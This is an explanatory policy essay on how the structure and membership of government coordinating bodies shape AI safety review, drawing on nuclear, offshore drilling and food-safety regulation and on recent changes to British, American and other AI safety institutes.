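# How the design and membership of government coordinating bodies affect AI safety review

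## What a coordinating body is and how a safety concern passes through it

Artificial intelligence falls to several government ministries at once. An economics ministry looks to AI for investment and jobs, while an interior ministry has to consider how criminals will use it. A coordinating body is a committee or unit that aligns the decisions of several ministries or agencies on one subject. It is an inter-ministerial committee if its members are ministers or officials who speak for their ministries. Two recent examples are India's AI Governance and Economic Group and the British AI Cabinet Committee. Many such bodies have a promotional goal, which is an official aim to expand an industry or technology. They also deal with safety review, an official examination of whether an AI system or policy could cause serious harm. How much weight safety review gets relative to growth depends partly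 on who sits on the committee, who writes its papers and what rules it follows. No AI body has operated long enough for anyone to measure its results, so most of the evidence on these questions comes from older fields and from theory.

Usually one ministry, the lead ministry, drafts the proposals and either chairs the committee or runs its secretariat. The secretariat is the staff who prepare the agenda, papers and minutes. A body's placement is the ministry or office it belongs to and whom it reports to. Its mandate is the text that sets its purpose, tasks and powers. A mandate can be a long statute or as short as one sentence. The UK government's *Cabinet Committee List* names each committee's chair and members and gives its terms of reference, which for one committee say only that it responds to events in the Middle East.

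Some committees make decisions and others only advise. *Cabinet Committees*, an undated explainer on the website Politics.co.uk, states that a British Cabinet committee's decisions have the same status as the Cabinet's own. New Zealand's committees also make decisions, but the full Cabinet then confirms them, according to *What is Cabinet material*, a guide from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A German working group on climate adaptation had less power. It drafted a plan, which the cabinet approved in 2011. If a government has the legal power to delay the release of an AI model, a committee that makes decisions can use that power, but an advisory committee can only ask someone else to use it.

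### Six stages

Suppose an official works at an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. She finds that a new model can break into a water plant's control software with almost no human help. The company developing it plans to release it in sixteen days. She wants the government to ask for a six-week delay so the company can fix the problem. Her institute belongs to the technology ministry, which leads the inter-ministerial committee on AI and has spent a year persuading the same company to open an office in the country. The committee meets in ten days, and then not for another month.

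Her finding first has to get on the agenda. *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems?* (Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert, 2016) studied three German groups. In two of them, a single ministry chaired the meetings, proposed the agenda and supplied the drafts. A technology ministry in that position has little reason to list an item that embarrasses it. Deadlines can also keep an item off the agenda, even when nobody wants to block it. Under the New Zealand government's *Memo to Ministers re Cabinet and Cabinet Committee processes*, a paper that misses the cut-off, typically 10am on the Thursday before the meeting, waits for the next one, and whoever writes it must consult other departments beforehand. The official would have six days to meet the deadline. If she missed it, the committee would take up the model more than three weeks after its release. Rules can loosen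 control of the agenda. New Zealand keeps a list of matters that must go to Cabinet, including significant policy issues and controversial ones, and a government could add dangerous AI capabilities to a similar list.

Ministers will read a briefing paper, not the tester's report. New Zealand caps such papers at ten pages, so whoever drafts the paper must choose what goes in and can keep the concern from reaching ministers. The technology ministry's draft may reduce her finding to a phrase about residual cyber risk. Its options may range from release with monitoring to release with a public notice, and leave out delay. Officials from other ministries could object, but they see the text late. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet gives the committee of officials that supports each ministerial committee access to a paper when a department uploads it for a minister's approval.

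Membership determines who can correct this at the meeting. The institute has no seat, so the technology minister speaks for it. The interior minister might raise the water plant if her staff recognised that the phrase about residual risk referred to it, and if she saw it as her responsibility. Members of the German adaptation group told Radtke and colleagues that their main task was to advocate their own ministries' interests.

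The outcome in committee then depends on the decision rule and the default, meaning what happens if the members don't agree. If the committee works by consensus, any one minister can block a decision, which helps whichever side prefers the default. One minister can therefore prevent a delay if the company may release its model unless the government objects, or hold the release back if the company needs approval first. Ministers can also decide between meetings. The UK government's *Record Selection Policy* lists "write rounds", which settle a matter outside committee, among the records to keep. A write round might settle a question that cannot wait a month, though again somebody with standing has to start it.

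A minister who loses can go higher only if she has an escalation right, a member's power to take a lost or blocked question to a higher authority. British committees that cannot agree must turn to the full Cabinet. This rule covers deadlock, but a minister who lost the argument would need a further right, and the official, who is not a member, has none. The higher authority is also not always willing to take up the question. Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, recall an earlier finding that the German Cabinet was generally unwilling to act while ministries were still in dispute. Ministries therefore designed their proposals to avoid objections from one another.

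Even if the company releases the model on schedule, the finding could still do some good if parliament or the operators of water plants learn of it, which depends on the rules for publication. Under *working assumption re cabinet papers*, an undated British guidance note, officials who handle information requests are expected to withhold Cabinet and committee papers in the vast majority of cases. Publishing the minutes would not help much, because DPMC tells ministers' staff that minutes usually follow the recommendations in the paper and do not record the discussion. There is good reason for this secrecy, since ministers argue more frankly in private, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a committee weighed the finding and rejected it or never saw it.

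### Negative coordination and the first draft

The technology ministry can get its way through most of this process without acting in bad faith. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf used the term negative coordination for a routine in which one ministry writes a draft and the others check it only for damage to their own interests. He and Renate Mayntz found in the 1970s that the German federal bureaucracy mostly worked this way. Scharpf (1993) argued in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* that, under the right conditions, the routine limits the harm that one unit's decisions do to others. It also gives a good deal of power to the ministry that writes the draft.

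Part of that power comes from how narrowly the other ministries check the draft. They ask whether it hurts them, and seldom whether it is good policy. One interviewee told Radtke and colleagues that members of the German group on raw materials, which the economics ministry led, exchanged information freely but "you don't discuss the reasonableness". The lead ministry judged that. Such a system can miss a danger that falls outside every ministry's field, as many dangers from AI do.

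The rest of the drafting ministry's advantage comes from moving first. Suppose a technology ministry values light rules for AI at 3 and strict rules at 1, an interior ministry values them the other way round, and both value having no common policy at 0. If the technology ministry drafts, it proposes light rules, and the interior ministry accepts them because 1 is better than 0. If the interior ministry drafts, strict rules pass for the same reason. Scharpf and Mohr describe this advantage for situations in which every side prefers some agreement to none. It disappears if the interior ministry would rather have no policy than light rules, because it can then credibly threaten to block the draft.

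Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, whatever their aims. The environment ministry led the German adaptation group, and the group's drafts reflected that ministry's view. But the ministry could not dictate the final plan, because every ministry had to agree to it. Each project in the plan stayed under a single ministry. The study rests on 24 interviews in one country, and German ministries are unusually independent of one another, so the first draft may have less influence elsewhere.

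When every member has a veto, adding members also makes any change harder. Scharpf and Mohr calculate that if members' interests are unrelated and proposals are random, each member other than the proposer accepts with probability 1/2, so a committee of *n* members agrees with probability (1/2)^(*n*−1). That is 1/4 for three members and less than 1 percent for eight. Real ministries share many interests and would agree far more often, but adding members still makes agreement less likely. Scharpf and Mohr also point out that when circumstances get worse, a pure veto system keeps the old policy for as long as any member gains from it. Rules written for last year's AI models could therefore stay in force long after the models had changed.

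The alternative is positive coordination, in which the ministries concerned write the draft together. The third German group, on immigration, used this method. The interior and foreign ministries shared the lead, and the development ministry joined them in the steering group that merged the results. The sub-groups had only begun to meet when the interviews took place, so it was not yet clear whether they would produce a joint strategy. Joint drafting takes more time and staff, and Scharpf and Mohr warn that negotiators who struggle to agree among themselves are even more likely than a single actor to ignore harm to people outside the negotiation. Their computer simulations produced good results when the two methods were combined, so that a small group drafted jointly and then had to win everyone else's consent, with compensation where needed. Under this approach, the technology and interior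 ministries would write the AI paper on the water plant together before the other ministries saw it.

### The multitask problem

Who drafts matters more if the lead ministry gives safety and growth unequal attention, and there is a well-known reason to suspect that it will. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure some of them better than others. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and good writing and teach whatever is on the test instead.

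In the simplest version the worker divides effort between two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂. Pay rises by *a*₁ for each unit of the first and *a*₂ for each unit of the second, and the personal cost *C* depends only on total effort. Leaving aside a term for risk, the worker chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to make this as large as possible:

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

An hour of work takes the same effort on either task, so if the bonus rate for the first task, *a*₁, is larger than the rate for the second, *a*₂, the worker spends every hour on the first. If nobody can measure the second task, *a*₂ is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer may then do best to pay a flat wage with no bonus.

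Most officials earn a flat wage, but concern for their reputations can still lead them to neglect safety. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) explains that promotion and later jobs depend on an official's reputation, which forms around the results that other people look at. If everyone judges an official by the investment she brings in, careful safety work does nothing for her career and she neglects it. Her safety results then reveal little about her talent, which gives people reason to keep ignoring them. Officials in Tirole's models can sometimes divide their effort between two goals, but in one example a slight personal taste for either goal is enough to upset the balance. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) found that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when outsiders cannot tell which mission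 an agency is pursuing. These results come from models; how strongly the effect operates in a given ministry is an empirical question.

Some invented numbers show how large the distortion could be. Suppose a unit has 100 working days a year to divide between promoting AI investment and reviewing AI systems. Each day of promotion creates 10 jobs. Without review, the chance of a serious accident is 10 percent a year. Each of the first 50 days of review lowers that chance by 0.1 percentage points, and further days have no effect. The country would give up 40,000 jobs to avoid such an accident.

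| | 100 days on promotion | 50 days on each |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs created | 1,000 | 500 |
| Chance of an accident | 10% | 5% |
| Expected loss from accidents, in jobs | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Balance | −3,000 | −1,500 |

The even split is better by the equivalent of 1,500 jobs, but it looks half as good in the annual report. Most years pass without an accident under either plan (nine in ten without review and nineteen in twenty with it), and nobody can count the accidents that were avoided. One remedy in Holmstrom and Milgrom is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another.

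### The cost of caution

The example's conclusion would reverse if a day of review lowered the chance of an accident by only 0.01 points. That day would then be worth 4 jobs, against 10 for a day of promotion, and the unit would do better to review nothing. A review that ignores the harm from delay can also do damage. Six weeks' delay might keep the new model out of hospitals that would have used it to read scans, and the patients harmed by this are as hard to count as the accidents avoided. A reviewer who is held responsible only for accidents will ask for delay whenever she is in doubt. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the same risk in business, where people who own an asset may use it too cautiously unless they have strong incentives to produce.

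Somebody therefore has to weigh the two, which is hard to do by formula. Tirole gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. A reasonable cost depends on the available technology, unemployment and other factors, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A committee of ministries is a sensible place to make this kind of judgement, and arguing for jobs there is an economics ministry's proper role.

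Tirole goes further and defends one-sided ministries. He compares them to lawyers in a trial, who aren't impartial but help the court learn more because each makes the best case they can. His argument assumes that whoever decides will use the information well and that each side has its own advocate. The water plant case doesn't meet the second condition, because the technology minister has to speak for both sides.

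## Separating safety from promotion in nuclear power, offshore drilling and food

In the water plant example, the technology minister had to represent both growth and safety. Safety reviewers in older fields have often worked inside bodies with the same two jobs. Governments have tended to move them out after an accident or a scandal, on the reasoning that officials who want an industry to grow will go easy on it. Nuclear power, offshore drilling and food provide some support for this reasoning. But the separated regulators also had problems, and the one large statistical comparison does not show agencies sacrificing safety to their other work.

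### Nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a Harvard dissertation, critics in the 1960s and early 1970s said its rules were too weak to prevent a serious accident or limit the harm from one. In 1974 Congress split up the AEC, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a new energy research agency. But much of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

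The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety made separation an international obligation. Article 8(2) requires each member state to take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article does not require the two to be in different ministries, so each government can decide how much separation is enough. Other members can criticise that choice at review meetings but cannot penalise the government for it.

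Japan had joined the convention, yet its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. Parliament chartered its first independent commission, NAIIC (2012), to investigate. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and found that the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all its power, but NISA had not made the company prepare for one.

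NISA's place in the industry ministry only partly explains this. Japan's second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was in the Cabinet Office, outside the industry ministry, yet its 1990 design guidelines did not require operators to plan for a long loss of power. The commission was advisory and could not have forced TEPCO to act, but its placement did not prevent it from giving better advice.

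The government first planned to merge the two bodies into an agency under the environment ministry. In September 2012 it instead set up the more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a five-member commission that is attached to the ministry but does not take instructions from its minister. Every reactor had to meet new safety standards before it could restart. Rules that took effect in July 2013 let a reactor run for 40 years, with one extension of up to 20, according to World Nuclear News' *NRA approves use of Japanese reactors beyond 60 years* (2023).

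Ten years later the NRA gave up the lifetime rule. On 10 February 2023 the cabinet adopted a plan to maximise the use of nuclear energy, which included longer lives for ageing plants, as Claims Journal (2023) reported. Three days later, at an extraordinary meeting, the NRA approved removing the limit from the reactor regulation law. The NRA usually decides by consensus, but its chairman called a vote because one of the five commissioners, Akira Ishiwatari, opposed the change, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Ishiwatari, who reviewed protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, argued that no new scientific finding called for it. Many of the 1,749 public comments also opposed it. Parliament passed the law in May 2023 and moved the limit to the Electricity Business Act, which the industry ministry administers. The new limit excludes time a reactor spent offline for inspections, so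 a reactor can now run past 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Sendai units to operate for another 20 years*.

Critics saw the promoters of nuclear power taking back a safety rule, the fixed limit on how long reactors can run. The NRA had argued since 2020 that how long the country uses its reactors is a question of energy policy, and that its own job is to check whether each one is safe. It still does that job. Operators of reactors older than 30 years need its approval for a management plan at least once every ten years, and in 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because of a possible active fault beneath it. The NRA's position is reasonable as far as it goes, because a reactor doesn't suddenly change when it turns 40. But a fixed limit, unlike case-by-case review, can stop a plant even when its operator has a persuasive argument and the government wants the electricity.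 Stopping a plant now depends on the NRA alone, through its review of each reactor.

### Offshore drilling

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected the money they owed. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up MMS. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) quotes his explanation that the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 the department had divided MMS's work between a leasing bureau, a safety bureau and a revenue office.

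The evidence against MMS looked strong. Interior's inspector general reported in 2008 that staff in a revenue programme had accepted meals, trips and parties from oil companies. A second report, in May 2010, said that staff at an office overseeing drilling in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had gone hunting and fishing with people from the industry. Some MMS scientists also complained that the agency gave too little weight to their findings on environmental risk when it decided what to lease.

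Carrigan examined MMS's conflicts one at a time and found little sign that collecting revenue had weakened safety work. Much of the revenue division was in Colorado, far from the inspectors in the Gulf, and it used different computer systems. From 1997, Congress let the offshore division cover part of its costs from higher rents on leases. Companies paid this rent only on leases that did not yet produce oil, so approving more wells would have reduced the income, and Congress fixed the amount in advance. This undercut critics' concern that the arrangement seemed to reward the division for letting companies drill. The two divisions also competed for money. Before the 1997 change, each extra dollar in the revenue division's budget was associated with about two dollars less for the offshore division.

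Leasing and safety were much closer together, since one division did both, and here Carrigan accepts that MMS came to favour production. He attributes this mostly to politics. A 1995 law gave companies royalty relief to encourage deepwater drilling, and a 2006 law ordered MMS to offer more than 8 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. From the mid-1990s Congress held no hearings on the safety work. Public opinion moved the same way, from about four Americans prioritising environmental protection for every one prioritising economic growth in 1991 to a slight lead for growth by early 2010. Carrigan doubts that a single-purpose regulator would have acted very differently under this pressure.

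Carrigan shows that a separate safety bureau would have faced the same pressure, but he can't show that it would have given in as much. The head of such a bureau would have had no leasing targets to meet and could have objected to a lease sale without contradicting their own agency. Carrigan acknowledges that separation can help if it makes officials better able to resist politicians.

In July 2026 the Interior Department undid part of the reform. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, puts leasing and safety back in one bureau and leaves the revenue office separate. The department argued that having two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems and made coordination harder, and that reviews had traced the disaster mainly to failures by the companies. Interior's own reviews and an independent commission had also urged the government to separate safety oversight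 from lease sales, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. These findings are compatible, because a company can cause an accident that a tougher regulator would have prevented. Senior Democrats had already asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight, according to the Office of Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026).

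If Carrigan's account of MMS is right, the department has kept the separation that mattered less for safety and combined the two tasks whose goals actually conflicted, although those tasks also most need to share information. The order requires the new bureau's director to set clear internal lines of authority for safety enforcement and to report on inspections within a year. It also commits the bureau to the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Interior offered no comparison of accident rates before and after the split, which would have been the best evidence for either side.

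### Food

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both food safety and the interests of farmers and food companies. Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986, and for years ministers assured the public that British beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a human form of the disease from infected cattle. The human form has killed almost 180 people in Britain. The Food Standards Agency took over food safety when it opened in April 2000. No minister runs the agency, which answers to Parliament through the health ministers and can publish its advice.

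The public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported later in 2000, concluded that the ministry had not made a policy of favouring producers over consumers, although most people blamed its double role. It found that officials had believed the risk to people was remote and had reassured the public because they feared an overreaction. The double role may still have contributed, because a ministry that works with farmers every day may find it easier to believe that beef is safe. An inquiry would have trouble detecting such a bias if officials themselves were unaware of it.

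BSE also discredited the scientific advice the European Commission received. Until 1997 much of this advice came from committees attached to the Commission departments for agriculture and industry. The Commission then moved all its scientific advisory committees to the department for consumer policy and health protection, as a British minister confirmed in Hansard (1997). Eight new committees replaced the six old ones and first met that November. The department also took over responsibility for inspection, but not for legislation. It gained 263 staff, according to CORDIS's *Consumer health and food safety*. Its incoming head, Horst Reichenbach, told European Voice (1997) that his task was to show everyone that the experts were "as independent as possible".

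The European Commission's *White Paper on Food Safety* (2000) proposed an independent authority to give scientific advice, run warning systems and talk to consumers. The European Food Safety Authority took over food risk assessment from the Commission's committees, while the EU's political institutions kept the power to make rules.

Of these reforms, the European one is the closest match for an AI safety institute, because it moved scientists who could give advice but not ban anything. The move made it harder for a department that promotes the industry to choose the experts or soften their opinions, but it did not oblige anyone to follow their advice.

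### A comparison of 144 agencies

These stories all start from a failure. To find out whether the pattern holds more widely, Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies, using ratings that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 government programmes between 2002 and 2008. He took only the part of each rating that scored, from 0 to 100, whether the programme had achieved its goals. He averaged these scores for each agency, giving more weight to better-funded programmes.

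| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |

The mixed agencies scored lowest. The gap was still about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for their funding and either their political leaning or their department. Combining different kinds of work did not usually have this effect. For example, agencies that combined research or grants with other programmes did not score significantly lower than others.

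Regulatory programmes in mixed agencies scored about 14 points lower than those in agencies that only regulated. But the mixed agencies' other programmes scored just as poorly, averaging 48.2 against 49.0 for regulation. This does not fit the usual view that mixed agencies neglect safety regulation to promote growth, since their regulatory programmes should then have scored lower than their other programmes.

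One possible reason is confusion about goals. In a staff survey, 29 percent of employees in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against about 32 percent elsewhere. Such confusion accounts for only part of the gap. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), more specifically attributes agencies' struggles largely to programmes that require conflicting stances towards the same people. A ministry that sought an AI company's investment while also questioning its safety tests would be in that position.

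These numbers call for caution because the executive branch was grading its own programmes, as the Cato Institute noted in a review of the book. Agencies with a more conservative reputation also received higher scores from a Republican White House. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so their average is uncertain by about 6 points. A mixed agency's "other work" could be anything from research to tax collection, so the study is about having several purposes in general and only partly about promotion. The multitask problem concerns work that nobody measures well, but the ratings depend on agencies' written goals, and an agency could have met all of them while neglecting a rare danger.

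It is also unclear whether combining tasks causes the lower scores. Carrigan himself suggests that governments may combine tasks because they are hard to do separately, and that such tasks might go badly under any structure. The 9.5-point difference therefore doesn't show that splitting a mixed agency would raise its score by that amount.

### Why disasters make a poor sample

Carrigan compared whole groups of agencies because people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon are easier to recall than an agency that combined promotion and safety for thirty years without an accident.

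Studying only disasters can make combined agencies look more dangerous than they are. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 100 dangerous industries. In 80 of them, one agency both promotes and regulates the industry, and in the other 20 the regulator is separate. Suppose also that the structure makes no difference, so every industry has a 5 percent chance of a disaster in a given decade. On average, there will be four disasters under combined agencies and one under a separate regulator. Someone who studies only the disasters may well blame the combined structure because four out of five happened under it. But the disaster rate is the same under both structures, since 4 out of 80 and 1 out of 20 are both 5 percent.

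Reforms made after a disaster will usually seem to work, because disasters are rare. If the government splits the four combined agencies after their disasters, there is an 81 percent chance that none of the four industries has another disaster in the next decade, and that would not show whether the split helped. Real reforms are even harder to judge because governments make several changes at once. Japan introduced stricter standards along with its new regulator, and the Interior Department tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers after 2010.

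Politicians also choose an explanation early. Salazar announced the end of MMS a month after the explosion, before the president's commission began its investigation. Voters want to see a response, and a minister can announce a reorganisation faster than engineers can work out why a well failed.

Studies of disasters can show how safety review fails, but not how often. The Fukushima investigators could establish what NISA knew about the tsunami risk and when. Such evidence would be just as useful for AI, but it doesn't show whether other agencies with the same structure ignored similar warnings or acted on them.

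### Information and influence

MMS replaced an earlier separation that had worked badly. Before 1982, one agency leased the seabed and another, the US Geological Survey, regulated the drilling. According to Carrigan, they duplicated some work and overlooked other tasks. The Geological Survey also collected royalties, and did this poorly because its scientists cared more about science. MMS therefore put leasing and safety in one division and revenue in another. Combining leasing and safety eased the old coordination problem, but separating out revenue created a new one, because the offshore division did not pass on production data that the revenue auditors needed. Carrigan found that until shortly before the explosion, Congress complained about MMS mostly over revenue.

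*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a formal model of this trade-off. In the model, conflicting goals harm an agency, but keeping them in one agency can still be better than separating them if the tasks behind them need a lot of coordination.

The same question arose about the US Federal Reserve after the financial crisis. Critics wanted Congress to take bank supervision away from the Fed, arguing that the Fed might protect struggling banks to hide its own mistakes in monetary policy. Defenders replied that regular contact with banks gave the Fed information it needed to set policy and lend in a crisis.

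An AI safety institute could lose information in a similar way if it left a technology ministry. Companies may describe their plans early to a ministry that can help them with investment or data centres, but they have less reason to tell an institute that can only criticise them, so the institute might hear about a new model later. A legal right to the information would reduce this problem, which would be worst where companies share their models voluntarily.

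Moving safety reviewers to a separate agency would not end their reliance on industry expertise. Inspectors at the US Minerals Management Service came largely from oil companies, and a former director compared their work to a mechanic's, which people have to learn by doing. In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed the research on independence and found that legal protections, such as limits on dismissing an agency's head, do not guarantee independence in practice. Staff moves between the regulator and more political agencies can affect independence as much as these protections do. They also note that some scholars expect an independent regulator to be more exposed to capture by industry, especially if it is funded by industry fees, though there is little evidence on this.

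Separation can also reduce a regulator's influence. Reviewers who share a ministry with the promoters may see a plan in draft, but a separate body may not hear of it until ministers have committed to it. Ministers can also take functions away from a separate body. In 2010 the British government moved nutrition policy in England and much of food labelling from the Food Standards Agency to ministries. After horsemeat turned up in beef products in 2013, the National Audit Office found that the division of responsibilities had caused confusion.

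Governments can also divide responsibilities between people inside one organisation. In 2010 Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chair for it, so that supervision would be one senior official's main job. Congress also moved consumer protection to a new bureau, which formally belongs to the Fed but has its own head, appointed by the president.

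## Where governments have placed their AI safety bodies

Governments have mostly set up their AI safety institutes inside ministries that also promote AI. Several countries ended the same arrangement for nuclear power and food. Britain and the United States moved away from it for AI in the summer of 2026. Britain transferred its institute to the Prime Minister's office, and the United States gave a spy agency a leading role in a new programme for testing AI models. Britain once planned a more independent institute but has not created one.

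### Technology and economy ministries

Four AI safety bodies started out with these hosts:

| Body | Launched | Host at launch | Responsible ministry or office |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 2024 | The European Commission's digital policy department (DG CONNECT) | The commissioner for technology |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry |
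| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| India's AI Safety Institute | 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |

The Japanese ministry housed the country's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident. It keeps the AI institute at a greater distance than it kept the regulator, in a separate agency.

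A technology ministry's contacts with companies can help the testers at its AI safety institute hear about new models early, but colleagues and voters will judge the minister who speaks for the institute largely on investment.

Britain's AI safety institute spent most of its first three years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also worked to attract AI companies. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government made permanent in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

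On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Some commentators objected that AI safety covers more than security, as GovInsider reported in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

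The same announcement included an agreement on economic growth with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. DSIT also presented the institute as a way to promote growth, because public confidence would encourage people to use AI. This is a good reason to test carefully, but a ministry that wants to keep the public calm, as the ministry that dealt with BSE did, has less reason to publish frightening results.

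Belonging to a growth ministry evidently did not stop the institute from testing hard or publishing quickly. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company kept it from the public. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. But the companies it tests are mostly American, so bad results do the ministry little harm. A damaging report on a company about to build a data centre in Britain would have been a harder test.

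The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since changed its name, has a similar host to the British institute but has had more trouble. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Yet its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. One director lasted only days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Two institutes with the same kind of host can therefore differ greatly in money, leadership and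 openness.

### Britain's move to the centre

In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, transferred AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. Two days later the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) listed the institute under the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two descriptions largely agree, because the new office combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office.

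The same office houses a new AI Taskforce, a working unit separate from the AI Cabinet Committee. The Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy, and its job is to transform public services and promote growth and prosperity. It reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet. Its chair, Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the Prime Minister. He also chairs a scheme to promote growth in the area between Oxford and Cambridge. The Cabinet Office's announcement mentions the institute in only one sentence, which leaves it unclear whether the institute's director reports to the Taskforce.

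An AI safety institute gains a good deal from being near the Prime Minister. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the UK's institute depended on a technology minister, who was only one of many Cabinet members, whereas a Prime Minister can usually get the others to follow. Voters would also blame the Prime Minister for a disaster, which gives him more reason than a technology minister to want to hear about a rare danger.

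The transfer may also help the institute obtain models, because access is now a matter between governments. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that it lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, although it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

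Burnham promoted the institute and met President Trump in New York that week. In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said conversations with the US government made him confident that this access would continue, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A Prime Minister's office is better placed than a department to hold such conversations, but nobody has shown that the transfer secured the access. The companies' agreements with the institute are still voluntary.

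The drawback is that the Taskforce is also charged with promoting growth. Because it directs the strategy, it has the same first-draft advantage as a lead ministry on a committee. Burnham wants AI to "power a new industrial revolution", and he will presumably judge the Taskforce by its progress towards that. If the institute's findings reach him through the Taskforce, the people who summarise them will have the same two jobs as the technology minister in the water plant example. The institute would also find it harder to appeal. When it belonged to a department, another minister could take up its concern and ask the Prime Minister to decide, but ministers will be slower to challenge a paper from the Prime Minister's own office.

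One person, Jade Leung, now has a post in both bodies. Until the end of September 2026 she was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. She then became the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Through her the institute can comment while the Taskforce is still drafting, which outside reviewers can seldom do. But the connection depends on a single appointment, and she is no longer the Prime Minister's adviser.

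The transfer has probably given the institute more reach without making it more independent. How much it gains will depend on whether its director can present findings to the Prime Minister in the institute's own words.

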